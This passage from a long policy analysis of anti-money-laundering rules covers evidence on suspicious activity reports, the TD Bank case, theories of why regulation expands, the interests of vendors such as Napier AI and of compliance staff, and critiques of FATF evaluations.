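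These estimates provide no good evidence that filing more reports produces more convictions, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. In the basic version, which uses average convictions over the following three years, β is 0.18 with a standard error of 0.16. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.49. At the top of that range, doubling the number of reports would bring 40 percent more convictions. Five countries also had no usable conviction data.

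Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only money laundering convictions. A report that helps convict someone of tax evasion does not appear in their results, and a huge case counts the same as a small one. They are more skeptical that reports deter crime by themselves. Banks are not allowed to tell customers about a report, so a launderer whose report leads to no investigation will never know it exists.

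They also cite *Are Bankers Crying Wolf?* (2023), in which dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues concluded that Italian bankers probably do file too many reports. The evidence from Italy is therefore less reassuring than the inspection results alone would suggest.

### TD Bank and the case for tougher penalties

Some banks report far too little. TD Bank left most of its transactions unmonitored for years, so it had little chance of detecting or reporting suspicious activity in them. In October 2024, the bank and its parent company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion in penalties, according to Traders Union's *FinCEN highlights seven BSA-driven cases in law enforcement awards*. FinCEN also fined the bank, in one of three cases that brought the agency's civil penalties for fiscal 2025 to more than $1.3 billion.

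Supporters of tough enforcement can fairly say that fines were too low to prevent this. TD's $1.8 billion penalty, spread over the roughly ten years of failings in its AML programme, comes to $180 million a year. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent an average of about $126 million each on AML compliance. If a bank with that budget expected to get caught, a penalty on TD's scale would cost it more than it could save by scrapping its whole programme. If it thought the chance was one in two, the expected penalty would be $90 million a year, and neglect could look profitable. The largest banks, whose median spending was $600 million, could save even more.

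This is consistent with the evidence of defensive reporting, because banks decide separately how much to monitor and what to report. Monitoring requires expensive software and many analysts, while filing one more report costs perhaps $100. A bank can therefore monitor too few of its transactions and still report too many of the ones it examines.

A large penalty for neglect could improve monitoring at banks like TD, but it could also increase defensive reporting at banks that already monitor well. To avoid the extra defensive reports, regulators would have to convince banks that failing to monitor will be punished much more severely than an honest misjudgement about one customer. FinCEN's 2026 proposal to limit enforcement to serious failures is a step in that direction.

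### More reports mean more work

Each additional report requires much more work than filling in the form. The surveyed banks reviewed 25 alerts for every SAR, and their 14,000 employees averaged about 1,100 alerts each. At those rates, banks would have to review 2.5 million more alerts and hire about 2,200 more people to file another 100,000 reports. This estimate is rough, since not all the employees review alerts and some extra reports would come from alerts that banks now close. But it shows why a bank that expects to file more reports will want more analysts, or software that vendors say can do some of their work. Some of the surveyed banks already used more than 20 computer systems for AML.

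The number of reports is also easy to present as an achievement. Jensen and colleagues note that international evaluations use it as a measure of success. Forvis Mazars introduced the 2025 record as "aiding financial crime investigations", although the total does not measure how many reports anyone used. An official who encouraged banks to file half as many would have to defend the drop, and would probably take the blame if a report that banks no longer filed would have mattered.

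## Who gains from wider rules

When a bank hires more analysts and buys more software to meet its AML duties, its extra spending is income for those workers and vendors. Other groups gain information or influence from the rules. Four well-known theories explain how groups that benefit from a policy can keep it growing even if it works badly, but they disagree about who pushes for the expansion.

### Four theories of why rules grow

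The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little. LexisNexis's total of $61 billion for the United States and Canada comes to about $160 a year per resident. Few people would campaign over $160 that never appears on a bill, while a new duty could bring a software company millions in sales. Olson's theory predicts suppliers will lobby for AML rules and bank customers won't lobby against them. But banks pay first, and they are few and well organised, so the theory also predicts they will resist unless they can pass the cost on.

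The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it to suit themselves, for example to keep competitors out. If this is true of AML rules, large banks should welcome duties that their smaller rivals can't easily afford.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described laws that banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups didn't need to coordinate. Yandle's theory predicts that campaigners against corruption and crime will make the public case for AML rules, while companies that profit from the rules push for them more quietly.

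The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) that policies create groups that depend on them and later defend them. His theory predicts that AML suppliers will mostly appear after the laws do, and will then resist cuts.

More than one of these theories can be right. Nearly all of them predict that somebody profits, so evidence of profit alone can't show which are right. What each group asked for, and when, is better evidence.

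### Software and data vendors

Regtech companies sell software and data services that help businesses meet regulatory duties. For AML, these are mainly transaction-monitoring programs and databases of risky people and companies. Forrester's breakdown of the $61 billion gives an idea of the market's size. Technology accounts for about $20 billion and outsourcing for about $7 billion, compared with about $26 billion for the banks' own compliance staff.

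The criminologist Antoinette Verhage was one of the first to study this market from inside the banks. *Between the hammer and the anvil?* (Verhage, 2008) distinguishes the "anti-money-laundering complex", in which authorities and private firms carry out the law, from the "compliance industry", which sells them tools, training and advice. Of the 74 Belgian compliance officers who completed her online questionnaire in 2007, only four said they used no monitoring software.

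Banks had little choice about using the software, because a 2005 circular from the Belgian regulator required them to monitor transactions with an automated system unless they could show they didn't need one. Verhage concluded that the industry "benefits extremely from each new kind of regulation" and that the industry and the public system preserve each other. She warned that people might stop questioning the system because too many interests depend on it.

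Her survey is good evidence that vendors profit, although the banks' federation distributed it and she could not calculate a response rate. She asked compliance officers what they bought and thought but did not ask what vendors said to legislators, so the survey is not evidence that vendors lobbied for the rules.

*Great expectations but little evidence* (Verhage, 2017) draws on 32 later interviews with compliance officers, police, regulators and people in the industry, and on 12 more with compliance officers in 2015. The authorities gave banks little feedback on which reports were useful, so banks tended to turn to vendors for warning signs and blacklists. Vendors can therefore influence what counts as suspicious without any change in the law. But banks still control the settings, and one compliance officer said he could ask his IT department for exactly 20 alerts a day.

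The market also grows when legislators extend reporting duties to more people and organisations. In Belgium, the number with these duties rose from about 30,500 in 2006 to more than 58,000 in 2011. Most of the newcomers were probably too small to buy much, but they still gave vendors more possible customers.

### How one vendor argues its case

Napier AI, a London company that sells AML software, publishes an annual index of how well countries fight money laundering and how much AI could help. Its best-known figures come from the second edition, announced in October 2025 (Napier AI, 2025). The company estimated that $5.5 trillion is laundered each year and claimed that AI could save firms $183 billion in compliance costs and return $3.3 trillion to the world's economies.

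| Edition | Money laundered | Share of world output | Said to be recoverable | Possible compliance savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.2 trillion | 5% | $3.13 trillion | $138 billion |
| 2025–26 | $5.5 trillion | 5% | $3.3 trillion | $183 billion |
| 2026–27 | $5.09 trillion | 4.3% | $3.05 trillion | $143 billion |

According to Napier AI's *Global Economies Can Save $3.13 Trillion Annually Using AI*, the inputs include GDP, crime data from the UN and the Organized Crime Index, and compliance scores from FATF and the Basel AML Index. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Basel AML Index 2025 reveals uneven progress in the global fight* (2025) describes its index as a ranking of countries by vulnerability to financial crime and capacity to counter it. Such a ranking contains no dollar amounts, so Napier has to choose how to convert scores into money, and the totals depend on that choice.

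Bastiman (2026), Napier's chief data scientist, writes in *The countries poised to win the fight against money laundering with AI* that it is well documented that criminals launder 5 percent of world output, and finds the rising value of the losses more interesting. But 5 percent is also the top of a range the IMF gave in 1998 without documenting it. At a constant 5 percent, the dollar amount rises whenever the world economy grows. The increase from $5.2 trillion to $5.5 trillion is what 5 percent would give if world output rose from $104 trillion to $110 trillion, so it is not evidence that laundering became more common.

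The latest edition reports a fall of 3.84 percent, which Napier AI calls "the first sign the tide is turning". However, its total of $5.09 trillion is 7.5 percent below the previous edition's $5.5 trillion. The company says it revises earlier data when its sources cover more countries. If the 3.84 percent refers to dollars, the previous edition's total was revised to about $5.29 trillion, and that revision accounts for about half of the apparent fall.

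The $3.3 trillion is even less reliable. In all three editions, the recoverable amount is about 60 percent of the total, and the Napier AI page for the latest one explains that this is what countries would recover if they all matched the best performer. That requires three assumptions:

- The best performer has less laundering because of its AML work, and not because it has less crime or a smaller financial centre. Bastiman herself has said that financial hubs are much more vulnerable.
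- Other countries could match it by buying AI, even if the best performer did not get there that way.
- Money that criminals launder is lost to the economy, although they spend or invest much of it there.

The calculation may also be partly circular. FATF's compliance scores are among the inputs, so if the model assigns less laundering to countries with better scores, its results will suggest that better compliance reduces laundering whether or not it does. The $3.3 trillion figure is also more than the $3 trillion that Pol gives for all criminal proceeds.

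The claimed savings have a similar problem. *Compliance-first AI*, by Napier's chief executive, Watson, puts worldwide compliance spending at $274 billion a year, so savings of $183 billion would cut it by two-thirds. The same savings would be 89 percent of LexisNexis's later total of $206 billion, and no bank could plausibly meet its current duties on a ninth of its budget.

The savings also rose by $45 billion between the first two editions, but only about $3 billion of that came from the United States, Germany and France, which have the largest potential savings. The rest must have come from other countries, including those new to the index, or from a change of method.

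Napier also reports that 73 percent of respondents called AI "very useful" for flagging transactions. Watson gives the same figure for a different task, learning from completed investigations. According to FinTech Global's *What the Napier AI / AML Index reveals about trust*, Napier interviewed executives at 25 institutions. If the percentages come from those interviews, one person's answer changes them by four points.

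Other companies repeat Napier's $5.5 trillion figure anyway. Kroll, a consultancy that advises on financial crime, compares it in *The Money Laundering Surge* with the older UN and IMF estimate of $800 billion to $2 trillion, and takes this as a sign that the threat is growing. But $2 trillion and $5.5 trillion are each 5 percent of world output, and the second is higher because it was calculated for a larger world economy.

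Despite these weaknesses, the index is not an argument for wider duties. Watson writes that financial institutions have tried for years to outspend financial crime and failed. Napier assumes that ideal compliance spending is between 1.36 and 3.36 percent of the money laundered, or $75 billion to $185 billion if $5.5 trillion is laundered. On that assumption, banks worldwide should cut their spending by at least a third. Napier wants banks to spend less on staff and more on its software.

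However, if regulators abolished most of the reports, banks would have less reason to buy software that handles them cheaply. Napier probably benefits from heavy duties that banks can meet with AI, even if it complains about how much those duties cost.

### Consultants and law firms

In Verhage's survey, 57 percent of respondents hired outside advisers such as KPMG or Deloitte at least occasionally. These firms earn fees for explaining new rules, testing controls and repairing programmes that regulators have criticised, so they gain from complicated rules as well as wide ones. *New Governors on the Block* (Tsingou 2018) reports that banks have also recruited senior compliance staff from the four largest accounting firms, mostly for their skills in investigating accounts.

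Kroll complains in a marketing article that American enforcement lagged as fines declined, and blames deregulation and staff cuts at regulators. Kroll advises on enforcement, so it would benefit if enforcement picked up. But the complaint is weak evidence that Kroll influences legislators.

Lawyers have the most mixed interests. They earn fees from banks' AML problems, but FATF wants them to check their own clients and report suspicions. *Legal Professionals as Dirty Money Gatekeepers* (2020) describes the controversy this caused in national and international lawyers' associations, which resisted the role.

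### Compliance staff and the bodies that certify them

Compliance staff gain jobs, higher salaries and more influence inside banks. They have also made the rules stricter in practice, according to the political scientist Eleni Tsingou, who interviewed 41 people in banks, other financial firms, professional associations and government between 2008 and 2017.

Compliance duties can spread without a vote or a new regulation, which Tsingou calls "regulatory creep". A bank's compliance department adds a programme that the law does not require, such as an extra quality check on its own work, to impress an examiner. Once the examiner praises it in a written report, the bank can't drop the programme without risking a penalty, and the examiner may start asking other banks why they don't have one.

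Even staff who don't care about the size of their department have good reasons to do this, because examiners rarely reward clever judgements about risk. Tsingou found that training taught people to avoid risk altogether, despite FATF's risk-based approach. The weeks after another bank is fined are also a good time to ask management for money.

The main certifying body is the Association of Certified Anti-Money Laundering Specialists (ACAMS). It had about 20,000 members at the start of the 2010s and 45,000 by 2017. *Governing money laundering risk through professionalization* (Tsingou, 2021) put the number at more than 75,000. Employers usually pay for the training, and many now require the certificate or a willingness to get it.

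ACAMS is also the clearest case of a supplier asking for a new duty. Tsingou reports that regulators had discussed formally requiring some kind of certification in AML departments, and that ACAMS strongly encouraged them. A professional education company had owned ACAMS since 2016, so ACAMS had a commercial interest in the requirement as well as a professional one. But requiring certification would make existing duties more expensive without extending them to new crimes or businesses.

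Compliance staff face stress and personal risk in their jobs. In Belgium, a third of Verhage's respondents recognised the statement that a very strict compliance officer will get into trouble with management, and a third said they lacked the powers and means to do the job. Support for more rules was mixed, with 30 respondents wanting more specific criteria for reporting and 14 wanting more discretion. Specific criteria would protect an officer from blame, but some respondents warned that they would lead to automatic reports about innocent customers.

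For *Cops, Firefighters, and Scapegoats* (2021), Eren interviewed 22 senior AML specialists at major American banks about how they see a role that mixes regulation, law enforcement and profit-making, and what they consider success when those objectives compete. Eren describes an ambiguity similar to the one Verhage found in Belgium. These specialists work for a bank and depend on its management for promotion, so they can't be pure advocates for tighter rules.

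They also compete with the vendors for the same compliance budget, though both would lose from a large cut in duties. Tsingou notes that ACAMS strongly favors people managing technology over investment in technology alone, while Napier promises savings from software that does more of the analysts' work.

### Large banks and the cost of entry

Banks pay most of the direct costs and have often said so in public. According to Verhage, they and privacy groups blocked proposed American know-your-customer rules before the September 11 attacks. In her survey, 77 percent of compliance officers agreed that the government was shifting its own tasks onto banks.

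Banks and credit unions have recently asked mostly for relief, such as higher reporting thresholds and fewer pointless investigations. If Stigler's theory explained the growth of AML rules, the industry's largest lobbies would be defending them.

The more careful version of Stigler's argument is that large banks dislike the rules but suffer less from them than their rivals do. In GAO's figures, compliance costs averaged 2 percent of operating expenses at small institutions and 0.6 percent at large ones, which supports the premise that large banks suffer less. Belgian evidence also supports it, since Verhage found that the banks that developed their own monitoring software were often small ones with no parent company to supply it.

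Whether large banks gain depends on how much they can raise their charges. Suppose a large bank has operating expenses of $20 billion and spends 0.6 percent of that, or $120 million, on compliance. If small banks raise their charges by 2 percent of operating expenses to cover their own compliance costs, and the large bank does the same, it collects an extra $400 million and gains $280 million. If large banks compete mainly with one another, they may raise charges by only 0.6 percent of operating expenses, which covers their compliance costs but leaves no gain. If the bank instead spends $600 million on compliance, the median for the largest banks in the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey, it loses $200 million even when it raises charges by 2 percent.

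The rules are also a small obstacle for some entrants. The institution that spent the least on AML in GAO's study spent about $14,000 a year, which would not deter anyone able to raise the capital for a bank. The obstacle is probably much larger for a new money transmitter, because its customers look risky and it needs a bank account. A bank that refuses transmitters to save on compliance costs also weakens a competitor in the market for transfers, even if it doesn't intend to.

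A direct test of the entry-barrier argument would compare how many firms entered the market before and after a new duty took effect, in countries or industries that adopted it at different times. Without that evidence, the argument is a better explanation of why large banks might tolerate AML rules than of why the rules exist. Cheap compliance software would weaken the argument further, because new firms could rent it and avoid the expense older banks faced in building their own systems.

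Banks do support rules that bind their competitors. One of Verhage's respondents complained that customers shop around for the least strict bank, so a strict bank loses business unless the authorities enforce the rules everywhere. In 2000, large international banks founded the Wolfsberg Group and began writing voluntary AML standards. Tsingou attributes this partly to competition and partly to a wish for credibility.

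American bank associations also supported the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed alongside the AML Act of 2020. It required many companies to report their owners to the government, and banks hoped this would save them some of the work of collecting the same information. Anti-corruption groups supported the law because shell companies can hide stolen money. This is close to the alliance Yandle describes, except that the banks wanted to shift a burden to someone else.

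### Supervisors and police

Supervisors gain staff, budgets and authority from wider rules. UK AML supervisors spent about £57 million in 2024–25, up from about £46 million a year earlier, and had nearly 700 full-time staff, according to Moody's *When the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) comes to the UK*. Businesses bear far more of the cost. The latest British estimate from LexisNexis, a vendor, is £38.3 billion, about 670 times what the supervisors spent, though it covers more than AML.

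Experience in AML supervision can also lead to a better-paid job. Tsingou describes banks hiring former regulators and retired or senior law enforcement officials for top compliance positions. Most officials probably don't support rules in order to get such a job, but those who might want one have little reason to call the work pointless.

Police and prosecutors gain information that others pay to produce. They have asked for more of it, such as extra fields on the cash report. But some have also supported more exemptions, and FinCEN has proposed lighter enforcement. A theory that agencies always seek wider rules can't explain this.

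### Governments and campaigners

Finance and foreign ministries gain an inexpensive way to act abroad. Banks need access to dollars, so an American rule about whom they may pay can affect banks far beyond the United States. Verhage recounts from the Justice Department's case that BNP Paribas made about $8.8 billion in transactions involving countries such as Sudan, Iran and Cuba, despite repeated warnings from its own compliance departments. Some of the Belgian officers interviewed in 2015 said banks had learned from the case to take compliance seriously.

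Governments have openly asked for AML rules to serve foreign policy. FATF's members added terrorist financing to its mandate in 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. Tsingou also attributes further growth in compliance work to the use of sanctions in foreign policy. Foreign policy explains these additions better than vendors' sales do, because governments had strong reasons of their own to want them.

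Governments also save money at home. In the ACAMS podcast episode *Figuring Out Why Money Laundering Wins*, the journalist Oliver Bullough faults governments for deputising private companies and failing to pay for enough police and courts. A government that hires 10,000 investigators has to pay them from its budget, whereas banks pay for 10,000 compliance analysts. Olson's scattered costs therefore benefit the government as well as the suppliers.

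Anti-corruption campaigners gain very little money from the rules, and some charities have lost bank accounts because of them. The campaigners want governments to expose who owns companies, return stolen money and extend the rules to the lawyers and agents who help hide it. They often argue from cases of real harm, and nothing suggests that most of them do so to help vendors. Bullough's conviction leads him to call for a complete rethink of the system instead.

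Campaigners, companies and officials sometimes work together. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime brings together authorities, banks, technology firms and civil society groups. Its 2026 summit report, *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age*, says that legal frameworks give too little recognition to environmental crime and the financing of atrocities, which suggests widening the scope of the rules. It also admits that compliance costs hundreds of billions of dollars while confiscations stay small and nobody measures prevention. Yandle's theory would predict such an alliance, though not necessarily that it would publish the strongest argument against its own position.

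### Did the vendors cause the growth?

To establish that suppliers caused a rule, researchers would need to show that suppliers asked for it before legislators adopted it and that legislators would otherwise have decided differently. The evidence from Belgium and from Tsingou's interviews shows that suppliers profit and that one of them, ACAMS, asked for a requirement, but not that any supplier changed a legislator's mind about a major extension.

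The timing also suggests that vendors were not the original cause. The Bank Secrecy Act was already three decades old when ACAMS appeared in the early 2000s. Tsingou describes the growth of AML compliance as a direct result of the growth of the rules. Drug policy and terrorism explain the early laws and the 2001 expansion much better than vendors do.

Vendors could still have had more influence over later rules, because by then they had money and expertise to offer. Lobbying disclosures could help test this, but American law requires lobbyists to report only who pays them and which bills they work on, not which side they take. A vendor that lists an AML bill might want new duties, permission to use AI or a subsidy. Its written responses to official consultations would show its position more clearly.

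Pierson's theory fits the available evidence best. The laws came first and created an industry and a profession, whose members now have reasons to keep the system and make it more elaborate. Yandle's theory fits some episodes, such as the law on company ownership. Olson's theory fits customers but not banks, which are organised and complain loudly, yet have still lost many of these arguments. Stigler's theory explains least well where the rules came from, though it helps explain why banks want competitors to follow them.

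FinCEN's 2026 proposals to lighten some duties are a fairer test of Pierson's theory than past expansions. If suppliers now sustain the system, vendors and certifying bodies should oppose cuts that reduce demand for their services, even when banks and police support the cuts. If these suppliers mostly support the cuts or stay silent, their profits are probably a consequence of the rules and not an important reason the rules last.

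## How findings of failure become arguments for wider duties

Every few years a leak, a prosecution or an official evaluation reveals that criminals have moved large sums through the financial system. Legislators have usually taken this as a sign that more AML duties are needed, though they could instead conclude that the existing ones don't work. Suppliers' profits may help the rules last, but they don't explain this response.

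Anti-money-laundering rules tend to expand after a scandal or a poor evaluation reveals that criminals used a particular kind of business, product or country. Investigators trace the failure to a gap in the law's coverage or its enforcement. Legislators then add a duty, tighten supervision or bring in a new class of obliged entity. Some years later another scandal breaks elsewhere, and investigators find another gap.

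Confiscation is one example. The *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF 2022) acknowledged that countries recover only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds. FATF then strengthened its standards on asset recovery, for the first time since 1990 according to FATF (2025). It could also have asked, after thirty years of low recoveries, whether confiscation can ever take much of what criminals earn.

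### Why a scandal rarely counts against the rules

Suppose police discover that a gang laundered $50 million through estate agents who had no anti-money-laundering duties. Legislators may conclude that estate agents need them. But if the agents had been stricter, the gang might have used another route, and the new duties would mostly mean delay and expense for honest buyers. The discovery fits both conclusions equally well. If the agents already had duties, legislators can blame weak enforcement and ask for more supervision. To tell which explanation is right, they would need evidence of what the gang would have done under different rules, and hardly anyone collects it.

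A success would also be hard to recognise. Public Accountant quotes a calculation from *Chasing Dirty Money*, a 2004 book by Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman. High-level drug dealers, the ones who need launderers, receive at most 25 percent of the retail price of cocaine and heroin. If AML rules doubled the cost of laundering from 5 to 10 percent of that money, retail prices would rise by only

25% × (10% − 5%) = 1.25%.

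Reuter and Truman thought that doubling the cost of laundering money would be a massive achievement, and that the effects of anti-money-laundering rules are likely to be very hard to detect. So even if a duty works very well, crime figures could still look like evidence of failure, and officials can cite them when they ask for the next duty.

Politics also favours the conclusion that there is a gap to close. Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering: An Inquiry into a Disciplinary Transnational Legal Order*, asked why the system persists when the evidence for it is so weak. Part of their answer is that it rests on a "plausible folk theory" that crime generates billions, the money does harm, and FATF's rules will reduce both. The theory is simple and fits what people already believe about crime, so few of them examine it closely.

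They also point out that the people the rules hurt most have little political power. These include migrants who send money home, small charities, and bank customers flagged by mistake. Since 2001, politicians have also been reluctant to criticise anything that might help stop terrorism.

Scandals add to this pressure. When a corrupt ruler such as Suharto in Indonesia or Mubarak in Egypt falls and it turns out he hid a fortune abroad, campaigners in rich countries typically call for tougher rules. Halliday, Levi and Reuter add that such cases weaken the position of developing countries that might want lighter rules.

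Judge and Kashyap, who called the American rules "a largely one-way ratchet", put more weight on how Congress learns of weaknesses in the law. Congress often amended the law after hearing about a weakness, and most of the amendments patched the existing system. Before the AML Act of 2020, legislators seldom considered whether restructuring the system would work better than another patch. Judge and Kashyap suspect that people present every proposed change as essential and urgent, so there is never a good time to step back. They propose periodic reviews of the whole system that include people less involved in running it. That would be a big change, since Nazzari and Reuter found hardly any discussion of fundamental reform in any country.

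### How FATF grades a country

FATF's evaluations produce many of the official findings of failure. Halliday, Levi and Reuter describe how the IMF carried out evaluations between 2004 and 2012. The IMF studied a country's laws, sent its government a long questionnaire, and then sent four to six specialists for two or three weeks of interviews. The specialists drafted a report with provisional grades, and the country's officials usually disputed parts of it over several rounds. FATF's members then met to confirm or change the result.

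The present system has two sets of grades, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*:

- Technical compliance is about whether the country has the laws, regulations and powers that FATF's 40 recommendations call for. Each recommendation gets one of four grades, from non-compliant to compliant.
- Effectiveness is about whether the country puts them to use. Evaluators grade 11 "immediate outcomes", such as how well supervisors oversee businesses and how quickly the authorities can find out who owns a company. The four grades run from low to high.

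A country can do well on FATF's recommendations and badly on its effectiveness outcomes. In September 2022, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Pakistan complied with 38 of the 40 recommendations but was moderately effective on only one of the 11 outcomes. FATF had just sent a delegation to check that Pakistan had completed a 34-point action plan. The following month, satisfied that it had, FATF took Pakistan off its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, although the country's last effectiveness grades were close to the lowest possible.

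Governments care about the grades because foreign banks are wary of countries that score badly. Even Germany, which was in no real danger of being listed, sent a delegation to Washington to discuss the criticisms in a draft IMF report. A government can therefore pass a law because of a bad grade, even though its voters never asked for it.

### Do the grades measure results or activity?

An AML system can succeed in several ways that are easy to confuse. A country may pass the right laws, and its agencies may carry them out, for example by analysing reports and prosecuting launderers. That activity may change how criminals behave, and crime may fall as a result. Halliday, Levi and Reuter concluded that FATF's evaluations had concentrated almost entirely on laws. They saw little serious measurement of effectiveness even after FATF introduced effectiveness grades in 2013.

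When evaluators look beyond the laws, they tend to count what agencies and banks do. One common measure is the number of suspicious activity reports, but RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* (2025) cites a study of Italian reports from 2009 to 2021 in which only one in 16 contributed relevant information to an existing criminal case and one in 99 led to a new investigation. At that rate, another 100,000 reports would lead to about 1,000 new investigations, and probably fewer, because the reports seem to have become less accurate as banks filed more of them.

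German businesses filed 7,349 reports of suspicious transactions in 2008, a number that evaluators criticised as low in 2010. By 2014 the number had more than tripled, to 24,054. It is a reasonable guess that the criticism caused the increase, though nobody has proved it. Bankers later told researchers that the German agency receiving the reports had complained about their declining quality. If the guess and the bankers' account are both right, the evaluation led businesses to file more reports but made the reports less useful.

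A more direct way to test a system is to pose as a customer with suspicious money and see whether banks accept it. Researchers have learned useful things from such "mystery shopping", but as of 2019 no FATF evaluation had used it, according to Halliday, Levi and Reuter.

Judge and Kashyap also criticize FATF for not ranking its 40 recommendations by importance, which makes the results hard for outsiders to interpret. They add that the officials who represent countries at FATF often work inside the AML system, so they may be slow to question it. FATF's 2016 evaluation called the American framework "well developed and robust", though it found serious gaps. In 2022 the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, ranked the United States first for financial secrecy. Much of the difference comes from how much weight each assessment gives to the secrecy of American companies and trusts.

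Bullough's *Systemic rot, the launderers at ‘Buckingham Palace’ & zombie trusts* also questions which countries get punished. FATF put South Sudan on its grey list in 2021, during a humanitarian crisis and with civil war threatening the country's existence. Bullough finds it absurd to think that anyone would launder much money through a state without an effective government. He bets that Monzo, a British online bank that accepted customers who gave their address as Buckingham Palace, has laundered more money internationally than South Sudan. He has no figures for this, but he is probably right that Britain has no chance of being listed. FATF has since revised its listing process to target the countries that pose the greatest risk and to support those with little capacity.

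Costs seem to have played almost no part in the design of the standards. The people who drafted FATF's 2002 standards had instructions to ignore the system's costs, direct or indirect, according to a single unnamed source in a private communication to academic researchers. If this is accurate, the drafters could not have concluded that a duty cost more than it was worth, whatever the evaluations found.

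### FATF's reply

FATF accepts much of the criticism. Its 2022 report covered 120 jurisdictions and found that 76 percent had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But about 97 percent had low or moderate effectiveness at getting private businesses to prevent laundering. Only 10 percent supervised those businesses effectively, and only 9 percent were effective at keeping company ownership transparent.

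These figures could mean that good laws take time and effort to work, or that such laws don't achieve much. FATF chose the first explanation, blamed a "tick box" approach in many countries, and called on them to redouble their efforts.

Company ownership is a good test of the two explanations, because about 52 percent of the countries had adequate laws on it. Even if every effective country was among them, only about one in six of the countries with adequate laws (9 ÷ 52) was getting good results. FATF responded by tightening its rules to require every country to have a register of companies' owners or an equivalent system. In FATF's defence, this changes the method as well as adding work. Countries could previously rely more on what companies and banks knew, which had evidently not worked well.

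FATF has also changed how it evaluates countries. In the round that began in 2024, it plans to evaluate each country every six years, compared with an average of ten in earlier rounds. Evaluators must rate each sector as highly, moderately or less important, so that a serious problem in a large industry counts for more than a technicality in a small one. Their recommendations are supposed to name specific actions and deadlines. These changes are a sensible response to complaints that evaluations were slow and formal. But most of the 11 outcomes FATF grades still concern what authorities and businesses do, so a country can earn a good grade without evidence that crime has fallen.

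A separate change points toward lighter duties. In February 2025, FATF replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" in its recommendation on risk (FATF, 2025), a revision it had proposed as part of its work on the unintended consequences of AML rules (FATF, 2024). FATF wants countries to make more use of simplified checks for low-risk customers, partly because about 1.4 billion people have no bank account.

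FATF's procedures have made it easier to add duties than to drop them. Under the February 2024 version of its *Methodology*, countries must apply stricter measures where FATF considers the risk high, while simpler measures where the risk is low are optional. A government that exempts a low-risk business has to give evaluators evidence to justify the exemption, but it doesn't have to justify keeping a useless duty on the same business. The 2025 revision encourages governments to simplify, but they will probably remain cautious unless evaluators also start marking them down for excessive duties. The *Methodology* has begun to address this. For example, if there is credible evidence that measures disrupt legitimate charities, the country has to show that they are proportionate.

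### The case for closing gaps

There is a good argument for extending the rules after each scandal. A launderer needs only one way to move his money, so he will tend to choose the easiest. Judge and Kashyap draw on work by Michael Freeman and Moyara Ruehsen, who compare methods of moving money by volume, risk of detection, simplicity, cost and speed. If most launderers use the least guarded method, tightening controls on it should do more good than tightening controls on any other.

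Suppose a launderer can use three channels, and his total cost for each, including the risk of getting caught, is a percentage of the money.

| Channel | At first | After new duties on money transmitters | After new duties on property lawyers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Money transmitter | 8% | 14% | 14% |
| Property lawyer | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Cheapest available | 8% | 10% | 14% |

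The duties on transmitters make that channel 6 points more expensive, but the launderer pays only 2 points more because he switches to a lawyer. The reform worked and moved the problem, but the scandal about lawyers that follows looks like proof that it failed. If legislators give up then, they lose most of the benefit of the duties on transmitters. If they extend the duties to lawyers, the launderer's cost rises by another 4 points.

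Cryptocurrency may be a real example of a weak channel. FinCEN made clear in 2013 that AML duties applied to it, but took few enforcement actions for years. In 2023 the exchange Binance and its affiliates agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement over failings that, according to the Treasury Secretary, had let money flow to terrorists, cybercriminals and child abusers. Judge and Kashyap think the authorities could have blocked much of this money earlier and with less effort. The duty already existed, so the channel needed enforcement more than a new rule.

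The argument is weaker if launderers have a channel that no new duty can affect. If the example included a fourth channel of this kind, such as smuggling cash, at a cost of 11 percent, extending duties to lawyers would raise the launderer's cost by only 1 point, from 10 to 11 percent, and further extensions would achieve nothing. This could easily be true of drug dealers who spend most of their cash directly. Judge and Kashyap themselves call the weakest-channel idea an oversimplification, because launderers also stick to methods they know.

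Criminals also do not necessarily use every gap in the law, although FATF has compared the world's AML systems to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A country with weak courts is a risky place to keep stolen money, since someone else may steal it. Uganda has ranked near the bottom for AML controls without becoming a popular home for foreign fortunes.

The argument for closing gaps also implies that legislators should sometimes relax rules. If launderers can always smuggle cash for 11 percent, duties that raise the cost of using banks to 15 percent are stricter than deterrence requires. In practice, legislators would want a margin for error, and bank records help investigators in other ways. Still, someone who believed the weakest-channel argument would propose cutting duties on strong channels about as readily as adding them to weak ones.

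### What evidence would show learning

Extending the rules after bad evaluations doesn't show that legislators are learning from them, because they might extend the rules just as often after good ones. If they did so after nine out of ten evaluations of either kind, the results would make no difference. To show that evidence matters, someone would have to find cases in which results led legislators to drop a duty or reject a planned one.

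Launderers' fees would again be good evidence. If a new duty closes the weakest channel, criminals should pay launderers more or move to a channel they had avoided. If they do neither, the duty probably has not affected them. To detect a rise in fees, police would need to know what launderers charged before the duty took effect.

Without such evidence, one can still ask whether lawmakers gave themselves a chance to learn. They could have set a measurable goal, estimated the cost, scheduled a review of the results, or removed an older duty. These steps don't prove they learned anything, since a government can set a goal and then ignore it. But without a goal or a review, it is hard to see how anyone would discover that a duty had failed.

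### Split transactions and money transmitters in the United States

Congress banned structuring in 1986, after it realised that people were splitting cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 report. According to Judge and Kashyap, the legislative history suggests that Congress mainly wanted to stop people from helping the drug trade by moving its money.

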